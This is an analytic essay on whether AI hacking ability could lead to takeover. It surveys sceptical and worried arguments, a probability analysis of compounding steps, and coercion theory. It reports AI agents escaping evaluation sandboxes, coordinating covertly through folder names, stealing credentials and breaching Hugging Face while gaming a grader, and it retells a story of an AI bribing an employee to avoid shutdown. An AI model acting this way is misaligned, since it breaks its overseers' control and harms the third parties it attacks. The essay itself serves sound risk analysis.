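# The step from disruption to control in AI takeover arguments: the objection and the replies

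## How hacking enters arguments about AI takeover

An *AI takeover* is an event or process in which one or more AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future, against human wishes. The idea is about as old as computing. In a 1951 speech quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long, and thought they might one day "take control".

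Current arguments usually start from a *misaligned AI*, an AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. These goals need not be sinister. For example, a system is misaligned if its makers wanted it to do the work honestly but it learned to get high marks from an automatic grader by any means available. Many arguments also assume the AI is *superintelligent*, meaning much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The feared result is *disempowerment*, in which humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies.

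Everyday talk about hacking often fails to distinguish disruption from control. *Disruption* means stopping, damaging or corrupting a system so that others cannot use it. *Control* means directing people, production and force over time, despite opposition. A gang that locks a port's computers has disrupted the port, but it controls the port only if it can decide, month after month, which ships unload, and can get the dockers and customs officers to cooperate. Such control usually depends partly on *hard power*, the ability to compel people by physical force, as armies and police do.

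Hacking enters arguments about AI takeover because the barriers around an AI system, such as login permissions, network filters and monitoring programs, are mostly software. An AI that is good at breaking software can use that skill to get out, and it doesn't need a body to do so. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working remotely. It can act on the internet, order materials and give directions to people, all through a computer.

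The usual story then runs in four stages:

1. An AI becomes good enough at hacking to break into well-defended computer systems.
2. It escapes supervision, by getting out of the environment its developers confined it to or by defeating the tools they use to watch it.
3. It spreads through networks, takes over more and more machines, and becomes very hard to switch off.
4. It rules.

Sceptics object that the fourth stage, which involves people, factories and armies, does not follow from the first three, which involve only computers. The events of 2026 make it much harder to dismiss the early stages as speculation, as a sceptic could have done a few years ago.

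### Breaking into a defended network

The clearest measurement of hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model plays the attacker. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

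According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction was wrong. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that an unrelated infrastructure fault did not cut short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

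Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts, and protections that include signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login to it. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research section's built-in administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

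AISI told the models only this objective and had not planted a route for them to find. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the services they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network and nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One set of Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they effectively started inside the network. Mathur quotes AISI's plan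 to test outside and inside starting positions separately next time (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

The missing defenders matter most for takeover arguments, because the second stage of those arguments is about getting past people who are watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company. These differences could make a real company either harder or easier to attack, since attackers often get in through forgotten equipment.

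OpenAI's assessment broadly agrees with AISI's. The company's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model can reach it by, for example, devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule this level out.

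### Getting out and spreading

There is a real but limited example of the second and third stages. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents broke out of the sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

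OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident's beginnings to May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed. The sandboxes had one shared opening, an internal service called Artifactory from which agents could install software packages. The agent left a note there asking other agents for the file. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but by July 8 agents had started a new one by writing messages in folder names.

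The agents then used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the public internet, where they looked for answers to their test questions. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with newly discovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained full administrator rights on at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

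Ajeya Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents hunted for credentials, while others worked on exploits or on coordination. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm", but they also got in the way of each other's work. One agent hesitated over attacking a real company but went ahead after another posted "GO", and a few declined to take part.

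The intrusion did little damage for its scale. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products. The disruption to its research was greater. The company quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed major training runs and put its largest planned run on hold. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes Amodei acknowledging that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

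The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that unsolved set. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. The grader made no such check, and the continued attacks did not raise their scores. This behaviour fits the definition of misalignment above, though it involved no plan to rule anyone. Some agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which is the kind of behaviour that is predicted in takeover arguments for systems with ordinary goals.

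In terms of the four stages, agents got out of their sandboxes, and the people in charge were slow to understand it. One internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. The alert that exposed the full incident came only on July 19, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring it already used elsewhere, and it later estimated that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software setup.

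The agents' spread was also real but narrow. They reached dozens of servers at one company and some of OpenAI's own systems, and they gained a foothold on another cloud platform. They were still evaluation runs that OpenAI had started, so OpenAI could end them by stopping the runs, as it began to do on July 19. An AI in the third stage of the story would have to keep operating after its developer had stopped its runs.

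Other cases suggest that the episode was not isolated. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes a largely dormant German programmers' wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left roughly 18,000 posts, trading answers and ways around sandbox restrictions. Models have also become more capable since July. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which was led by an internal model of comparable scale. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved it every time they finished.

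### From one company to the whole internet

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued that a swarm with the same degree of misalignment and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers controlled by a single operator, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it. He proposed that AI companies slow the growth in their models' abilities and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with both proposals within hours.

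Amodei's phrase about the internet sounds like a prediction of AI takeover, but the harm he described in that sentence was economic disruption, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", such as businesses being unable to trade and systems having to be rebuilt. The sentence doesn't describe the swarm governing anyone, and it doesn't mention governments or armies. He did add that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him listing the loss of control over AI systems among the dangers.

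He had made the larger claim eight months earlier. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he imagined millions of copies of a powerful AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and Fortune (2026) quotes his judgement that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". That January claim assumes an AI far more capable than the July swarm, while the September claim is only about the internet and starts from something that had just happened. A botnet, however large, does not show that an AI could take over the world, so getting from the September claim to the January one takes a further argument.

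Security experts doubt that even the botnet is feasible. Sabin (2026) interviewed Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Dhamani called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and expensive, and others noted that a swarm needs costly computing power that an ordinary botnet does not. Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise.

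Dhamani also said that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Suppose the doubters are wrong, and a swarm gains control of most of the world's connected computers and nobody can remove it. Payments fail, hospitals go back to paper, and the disruption costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Soldiers still answer to their own officers, and engineers, farmers and tax inspectors have not agreed to obey anyone new. What would have to happen next for such an AI to rule?

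## The objection, premise by premise

Sceptics say that hardly anyone has given a usable answer to that question. Their objection has three premises:

1. Being able to break systems that run on computers is not the same as being able to run a society.
2. An AI that can only hack has no hands, territory or supplies of its own.
3. People who tell takeover stories name no mechanism that would close the gap, or they name a placeholder, meaning a phrase that gives the result of a step and leaves out how the AI would do it.

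Sceptics draw two different conclusions from this, sometimes within a page of each other. The weak conclusion is that nobody has shown how an AI that is good at hacking could take over. One convincing account of the missing step would refute it. The strong conclusion is that a takeover is unlikely. That needs separate evidence, because a takeover could be likely even if nobody has explained how it would happen.

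### Breaking systems and running a society

The first premise is hard to dispute. Around 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, asking how an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to the control of substantial physical resources. One reader cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, to show how little control such an attack brings. Whoever ran the worm could wreck centrifuges but could not use it to run Iran's nuclear programme remotely, build rockets and launch them at Iran's own defences. One fault can break a centrifuge, but a weapons programme works only if thousands of people keep doing the right things for years, and much of their work never passes through a network.

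AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a broader version of the point about the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all matter into them. According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, Walsh thinks the story rests on confusing intelligence with power. He argues that planning officers, courts and an angry public would stop even a very capable AI well before it had turned the world into paperclips. An AI that already commanded an army could ignore planning officers, but the step in dispute is how it would come to command one, and officials could still obstruct it until then.

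In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI's effective power depends on its cognitive capability, its autonomy, the resources it can reach, the authority people have delegated to it and its coordination with other systems. All five operate within a setting of institutions and safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki don't quantify these factors or assume that more of any one always means more risk. Hacking is a cognitive capability that can also bring in resources, as it did when the July agents collected credentials and server access. It brings authority only while the AI can pass for someone who has it.

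The second premise is about physical things. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists what AI runs on: electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and sprawling supply chains. People own and run all of this infrastructure. An AI that can only hack also cannot reach equipment that isn't on a network. Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

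Some of the expert scenarios also rely on people to do the physical work. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that sketched an attack with newly created pathogens in several places at once. Even in that scenario, humans rather than an autonomous AI oversaw the attack and carried it out.

The second premise depends mainly on the word "only". Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a robot body is one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, organisations and human operators. Somebody who expects a takeover can therefore grant the first two premises and add that a capable AI would not remain just a hacker. It would recruit people or buy equipment, or people would hand it control voluntarily. The disagreement is then about the third premise, and about whether anyone has described such a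 development well enough to judge it.

### Mechanisms and placeholders

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, presents the third premise as a complaint that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned superintelligence and then only "two or three vague paragraphs" on how the killing happens. Kaveh thinks these writers extrapolate from hacking a computer to the physical world.

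Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, also had trouble explaining how that would happen. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* quotes Coxon's answer when pressed, which was "synthesizing a new virus or taking down critical infrastructure" through a hacking spree. Coxon also conceded on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews. Both examples are ways of killing people or breaking things, and neither would put an AI in control.

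MIRI opened its request with a more detailed story by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI learns to design DNA strings whose proteins do specific chemical jobs. It emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as vibrations from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds more sophisticated ones, and so on up to full nanotechnology. The courier and the person with the beaker are ordinary enough. The difficulty is that Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the AI learns to design the DNA or how the first machine leads to full nanotechnology.

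A reader of the request warned that without a stated level of technology the exercise was an "underpants gnomes" story, after the cartoon characters whose business plan has a blank between collecting underpants and making a profit. Another reader supplied a version based on hacking. The AI tries a known flaw on many machines and searches each one it captures for passwords and software signing keys. Eventually it pushes out a software update that helps it get into nearly every computer. Later events support this part, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also combined leaked credentials with newly discovered flaws. But the reader addresses physical power only in the last sentence, where the AI uses its computers "to operate factory robots", and doesn't explain which factory it would be, who would deliver the steel, or why nobody would cut the electricity.

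The third premise isn't true of every takeover story. Steckler quotes Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who does describe a mechanism by which a takeover might happen. AI companies hand more and more work to their agents until a rogue swarm controls a company and the development of later systems, and by then governments and militaries may depend on those systems completely. Steckler thinks this would fail, largely because armies change slowly, but he has to argue for that and can't just say that nobody has named a mechanism.

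### Agreement about the gap

The complaint was made before the events of 2026. In 2022 James Fodor criticised three well-known accounts of AI takeover, by Yudkowsky, by Cotra and by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs need only roughly human ability, but there are very many of them. They make money, recruit human allies, research weapons and set up robots to build the weapons, until they can overpower civilisation. In Cotra's account, the AIs do decades of research in months. Fodor thought all three writers had neglected practical questions: whether extra thinking would speed up science that much, how an AI would develop and build new weapons, and why it would be good at manipulating large groups of people.

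Fodor's case is most concrete on weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and also takes years. Such projects need precision facilities, particular raw materials, repeated testing and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Much of the basic science for Yudkowsky's molecular machines doesn't exist yet. He argues that an AI couldn't get all of this knowledge from simulation, because it would lack the data and the computing power, so it would have to run slow experiments. He thinks a crowd of people hired over the internet could not build a nanofactory from scratch in a few months.

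These comparisons are with peacetime procurement, which is slower than building a weapon urgently. The Manhattan Project got from its founding to a tested atomic bomb in about three years. But it also employed more than 100,000 people, so it doesn't support the idea that an AI could do something similar in secret. Fodor doesn't call the obstacles insuperable. He says that he doesn't find the scenarios very credible and asks for detailed research into how a takeover could work, so he reaches the weak conclusion but leans towards the strong one.

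One reader who disputed much of Fodor's critique agreed that nobody had studied takeover properly. This reader observed that there is military science, knowledge about how to win elections, and some research on how to seize power in a dictatorship, but no general study of how agents surrounded by other agents accumulate influence and reach large goals over long periods.

Part of the reason may be who writes the scenarios. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cites Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, as saying that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it happening. Marcus still thinks Coxon's warning is plausible, though exaggerated on timing. The people who do know those fields have mostly stayed away from the subject. In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist reports having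 seen almost nobody in the discipline ask how a threat to the whole species would affect the structure of world politics.

People who worry about AI have voiced the same dissatisfaction, for example in an exchange over *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The article opens with the first nuclear test in 1945, when anyone asked to predict exactly how the new danger would play out would almost certainly have got it wrong. In one of its stories, an AI improves itself very quickly, until one day everyone in the world suddenly dies. One reader objected that this glossed over all the intermediate steps. Another found it telling that people had explored so little of what they regard as the greatest risk.

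The article's author replied that one should expect a story about very fast self-improvement to end suddenly, and that any guess at the technology involved would make the story less likely and almost certainly be wrong. The author thought slower scenarios far more probable, but had included the sudden one because a significant share of the people working on AI safety expect it. One of those people then agreed that any particular guess would probably be wrong, but thought that writers should offer some anyway as illustrations.

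The author is right that "the AI kills everyone with some weapon" is at least as probable as "the AI kills everyone with this weapon", since the second is a special case of the first. This is a reason not to bet on a particular weapon, but it gives no reason to think that any suitable weapon is within reach, which the 80,000 Hours story assumes. The exchange also shows how much standards differ, since the reader who objected to the missing steps recommended Karnofsky's account as a place to find them, and that account was one of the three that Fodor had found superficial.

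Sienicki and Sienicki set the standard higher than anyone else in that exchange. They lay out a chain for a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss: a hazardous AI process, real effects, large-scale spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, a catastrophe for civilisation, the failure of recovery, and finally the permanent outcome. Each step from one to the next "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". This is a strict rule to apply to the events of 2026. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can get out of a sandbox and have real effects on other people's computers. It is weak evidence about spread, since the agents reached few organisations and OpenAI could stop the runs, and it is no evidence that recovery would fail.

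Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?" The paper contains a story for each of five cases, which differ in whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, who. In the story where an AI intends it, an AI that runs a social media feed wants to avoid being switched off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, and the employee, bribed and a little frightened, hands over a copy of a far more capable system. The first AI asks the second to "please take over the internet". The second complies, and together they announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

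That takes one sentence, although the rest of the story depends on it. To their credit, Critch and Tsimerman include a step between that and the AIs' rule. More than a few percent of humanity, but less than half, accept the two AIs as their government, and a world war follows between those who accept them and those who don't. The mechanism is therefore human support. But the paper uses the placeholder again to explain how the loyal side wins the war, which it does "with the help of AGI on their side". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for an AI that outdoes people at all essential economic work.) A sceptic would first ask why a minority would submit to two programs because of an announcement, and how they would beat the larger side. The paper's story of unintended extinction is less open to this objection, because robots gradually acquire jobs, legal rights and votes until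 humans have no say left, without any need for hacking.

The weak conclusion weakens the position of anyone who treats takeover as nearly certain once a misaligned superintelligence exists, because that much confidence should rest on a worked-out argument. It matters less for someone like Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and, according to Free Press Journal, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. A person can hold that view while admitting that nobody knows how it would happen.

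### Arguments for the strong conclusion

Kaveh draws the strong conclusion. He has always assumed that machines better than the best humans are possible, but he considers extinction within the decade, or within the foreseeable future, highly unrealistic, chiefly because moving and building things on the scale required takes a long time and is hard to hide. He mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its darker ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills humanity in 2030 once people are in the way.

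Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the same ending on different grounds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). If one AI has such powers, technology has advanced far beyond the present. He argues that if the defenders have this technology too, the scenario's killing of humanity by biological means is far from certain. This is a better argument than pointing out the gap, because it gives a reason to expect the attack to fail. But it assumes that the defenders have AI systems that work for them, which someone who expects widespread misalignment would not accept.

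In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers advise examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind them. They have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They apply their advice to a 2025 RAND study that tried to rule out ways for AI to cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everybody. It found extinction through the climate plausible because an AI might secretly produce enormous quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry couldn't make more warheads.

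It is a fair question, and it points to a good example of scenario writers granting an AI great powers in one paragraph and withholding them in the next. Denying the AI its secret factories in both cases would remove the inconsistency, but so would granting them in both, and that would reopen the nuclear route. The essay shows that RAND's assumptions were inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong.

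These arguments are also limited because they are mostly about extinction, whereas an AI takeover, as defined earlier, need not kill anyone. An AI that ruled through living people would have the farmers, soldiers and power-station engineers that a hacker lacks, according to the second premise. Showing that an AI could not kill everyone by 2030 therefore doesn't show that it could not get people to work for it. The points about factories and freight still apply to any takeover in which the AI must first build its own machines.

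Steckler argues about takeover itself, and specifically about hard power. He sets three conditions. The AI must want to seize power, it must be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people must be careless enough to let it. He then describes three routes, which an AI might combine:

- It takes over existing weapons. In the most common version these are AI-enabled drones and other systems that the military built and then handed over to AI control.
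- It builds an arsenal of its own, in factories that it constructs or captures, or by persuading enough people to do the manufacturing.
- It gets armies not to fight. It might threaten, extort or cajole leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something like the American nuclear arsenal, so that resistance looks too dangerous.

Steckler finds obstacles along each route. He adds that the physical ones would take a long time to overcome, and that the world would grow more alert to the danger in the meantime. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, and he recognizes that a reader might dismiss each one as something an all-powerful superintelligence could manage. He replies that many unlikely events would all have to happen, and that this "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst scenarios "improbable by default".

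### Do unlikely steps compound?

Steckler gives no numbers, but we can test this reasoning with invented ones. Suppose that a takeover by one route needs five steps, that each has a 50% chance of success, and that the steps are independent, so success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This is the effect Steckler has in mind, where the whole takeover is very unlikely even though each step is as likely to succeed as to fail.

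Now suppose that there are four such routes, also independent, and that each fails about 97% of the time. A takeover fails only if all four routes fail. The chance of that is 0.969 to the fourth power, or 88%, which leaves about a 12% chance of takeover. (With three routes, the number on Steckler's list, it would be about 9%.) So although each added step makes a route less likely to succeed, each added route makes a takeover more likely. But the 12% assumes that the AI can try every route. If one failed attempt would put the whole world on guard, the AI gets a single try and the figure falls back towards 3%.

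The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is very capable and succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is weaker and succeeds at each step 38.75% of the time. The average for any one step is still 50% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 38.75%), so a forecaster who looked at the steps one at a time would notice no difference. But the very capable AI gets through all five steps 77% of the time, and the weaker one less than 1% of the time. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these give an overall chance of about 16%, which is five times the original answer, even though there is still only one route and the average odds at each step are the same.

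Each success is evidence that the AI is the very capable kind. The chance that it is starts at 20%, rises to 38% after one successful step, and reaches 90% after four. The fifth step therefore has about an 89% chance of success, rather than 50%. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying the steps' separate chances gives the right answer only if the steps are independent.

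Steckler is right that the steps compound and that a chain is never likelier than its least likely step, but this doesn't show that takeover is "improbable by default". The same five coin tosses give 3% or 16% depending on how strongly they are correlated, and examining each obstacle more closely on its own wouldn't produce either figure. Sixteen percent is still improbable in the ordinary sense, but nobody would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. His reply to the imagined reader also fails in the case where he needs it most, that of a superintelligence. A superintelligence that could overcome one of his obstacles would be more likely to overcome the others, so the unlikelihood compounds much less.

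The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of the problem. In early May 2026, someone could have listed five conditions for such an attack: test agents would have to find a way to communicate, their one shared service would need an unknown flaw, a public dataset would have to contain working credentials, the target would need further flaws, and the people in charge would have to fail to understand the warnings in time. If each condition had a 50% chance and all were independent, the chance of all five would be about 3%. All five were met within about ten weeks. This proves little by itself, because almost anything can be made to look like a string of coincidences afterwards. But the conditions were not independent. Hundreds of capable agents were looking for any way through, and the skill they used to find one flaw also helped them find the next.

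The two sides disagree about whether that carries over to the later stages of a takeover. If the same general intelligence helps an AI get past a firewall, defeat a general and overcome a shortage of steel, then each early success should raise everyone's estimate of its chances in the later stages. If the first premise is right and running a society takes quite different abilities from breaking into computers, then the results from Zero Energy provide a good deal of evidence about hacking but not much about the later stages.

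No one can settle this by producing better percentages. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction from AI, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. The political scientist in *We're all going to die?* attributes this to the lack of past cases from which to build a distribution. Critics usually make this point against people who give high estimates, but it applies equally to sceptics who give low ones. It is also a reason to stay with the weak conclusion, which doesn't depend on a probability estimate.

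A single hard step would support the strong conclusion more firmly than many middling ones. In the example with the two kinds of AI, suppose one of the five steps has a 10% chance of success however capable the AI is, because it depends on something like the time it takes to build a factory. The total then drops from 16% to below 2%, and if every route had to pass through that step, adding routes would hardly raise it. Sceptics who want to argue that takeover is unlikely would do best to find such a step and show that an AI can't get around it. Steckler doesn't claim to have found one, and he writes that none of his obstacles is insurmountable.

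## Disruption, coercion and control

The step in the first premise, from breaking systems to directing people, is the most obvious candidate for one that an AI can't get around. A hacker could try to take that step by *coercion*, which means getting people to act by threatening harm, in this case damage to systems. Coercion falls between disruption and control.

Disruption needs only access. Nobody has to agree to anything, and the attacker doesn't have to know how to run the system. Coercion needs a victim who decides to give in. Control asks for a good deal more:

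- People obey, including people who would rather not, and they obey new orders as well as the first one.
- Production continues, because a ruler without food, fuel or spare parts soon has nothing to direct.
- Rivals are unable to undo the arrangement, whether they are armies, courts or other AI systems.
- All of this lasts much longer than it takes to repair a computer.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from engineering and management theory. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Someone who causes a blackout has intervened once, but to run the country they would have to keep noticing how people responded, deciding what to do about it and intervening again for years.

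### Taking and hurting

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished two uses of force. A country can take what it wants by brute force, and its success then depends only on whether it is stronger than whoever is in the way. It can also use its power to hurt to get someone to hand the thing over. Hurting people gains nothing directly, so it helps only if they change their behaviour to avoid more of it.

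Schelling illustrates coercion with a policeman's arm hold. A blow can disable a man, but to get him to jail the policeman must either drag him or use the hold to make it painful for him not to walk. Brute force can do only what needs no collaboration, and very little of what keeps a society going can be done without collaboration.

The power to hurt therefore depends on the victim's choice. The victim has to know what the attacker wants, expect harm for refusing, and believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Schelling writes that certain death may stun people but gives them no choice.

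We can put these conditions into a formula, which is not Schelling's own. Let *H* be the cost of the threatened harm and *c* the cost of complying. Let *p* be the chance that the harm comes if the victim refuses, and *q* the chance that it comes anyway if the victim complies. A victim who cares only about these costs gives in when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

Stories about hacking mostly describe ways to make the threatened harm, *H*, large. But if the harm is as likely after surrender as after refusal, then *p* − *q* is zero and the threat gives no reason to surrender, however large *H* is.

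Whether an attack coerces also depends on who makes the decision. Schelling recalls that Churchill worried in 1940 that German bombs would frighten Londoners away from work. To the people under them the bombs were pure pain, but to the government they were a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to coerce it. Similarly, a power cut makes households suffer, but for military commanders it is a supply problem that they can partly solve with generators.

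The political scientist Erik Gartzke applied this reasoning to computer networks in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He complained that writers on cyberwar inferred what would happen from what attackers could do, and hardly asked what attackers would gain. Most of the damage would be temporary, since engineers can repair a power grid or a phone network fairly quickly. An attacker who wants a lasting gain has to exploit the interruption with something else, usually soldiers. Gartzke compared this to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still needed infantry to break through. He concluded that cyberwar mainly helps states that already have strong ground forces. An AI with no forces is an extreme case of the attacker he expected to gain least.

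Gartzke also thought hacking was a poor tool for coercion. A government that is told it is about to lose its phone network will suspect a bluff. The attacker can prove otherwise only by showing what it can do, which helps the defenders find the weakness and fix it. He calls such abilities "use and lose". Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remained almost as dangerous after the United States revealed in the 1990s that it had them, because countermeasures were slow to arrive.

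Lucas Kello took the opposing view in the same issue of the journal. *Correspondence*, a later exchange there, quotes him as saying that cyber weapons expand "the range of possible harms between the concepts of war and peace". This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Gartzke's question, which was what an attacker would gain from the harm.

### What cyberattacks have won

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) looked for an effect of cyberattacks on physical fighting. They collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks by the two sides of the conflict in Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016, and on 26,289 violent events in the Donbas region from February 2014 onwards. They kept only events that more than one source had reported.

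They then fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several daily series from the recent values of all of them. The four series were government violence, rebel violence and each side's cyberattacks, and the model adjusted for elections, ceasefires and holidays. If cyber coercion worked, one side's violence should have fallen after a burst of cyberattacks by the other side.

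Cyberattacks didn't provoke physical violence, but physical violence did. After a surge in rebel attacks, government operations rose and peaked about two days later. Over 30 days, shocks to government operations explained 12% of the variation in rebel violence, and shocks to rebel attacks explained 7% of the variation in government operations. The largest such figure for cyberattacks was 2%. The hackers didn't respond to each other either. Kostyuk and Zhukov repeated the analysis on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria's civil war, with similar results.

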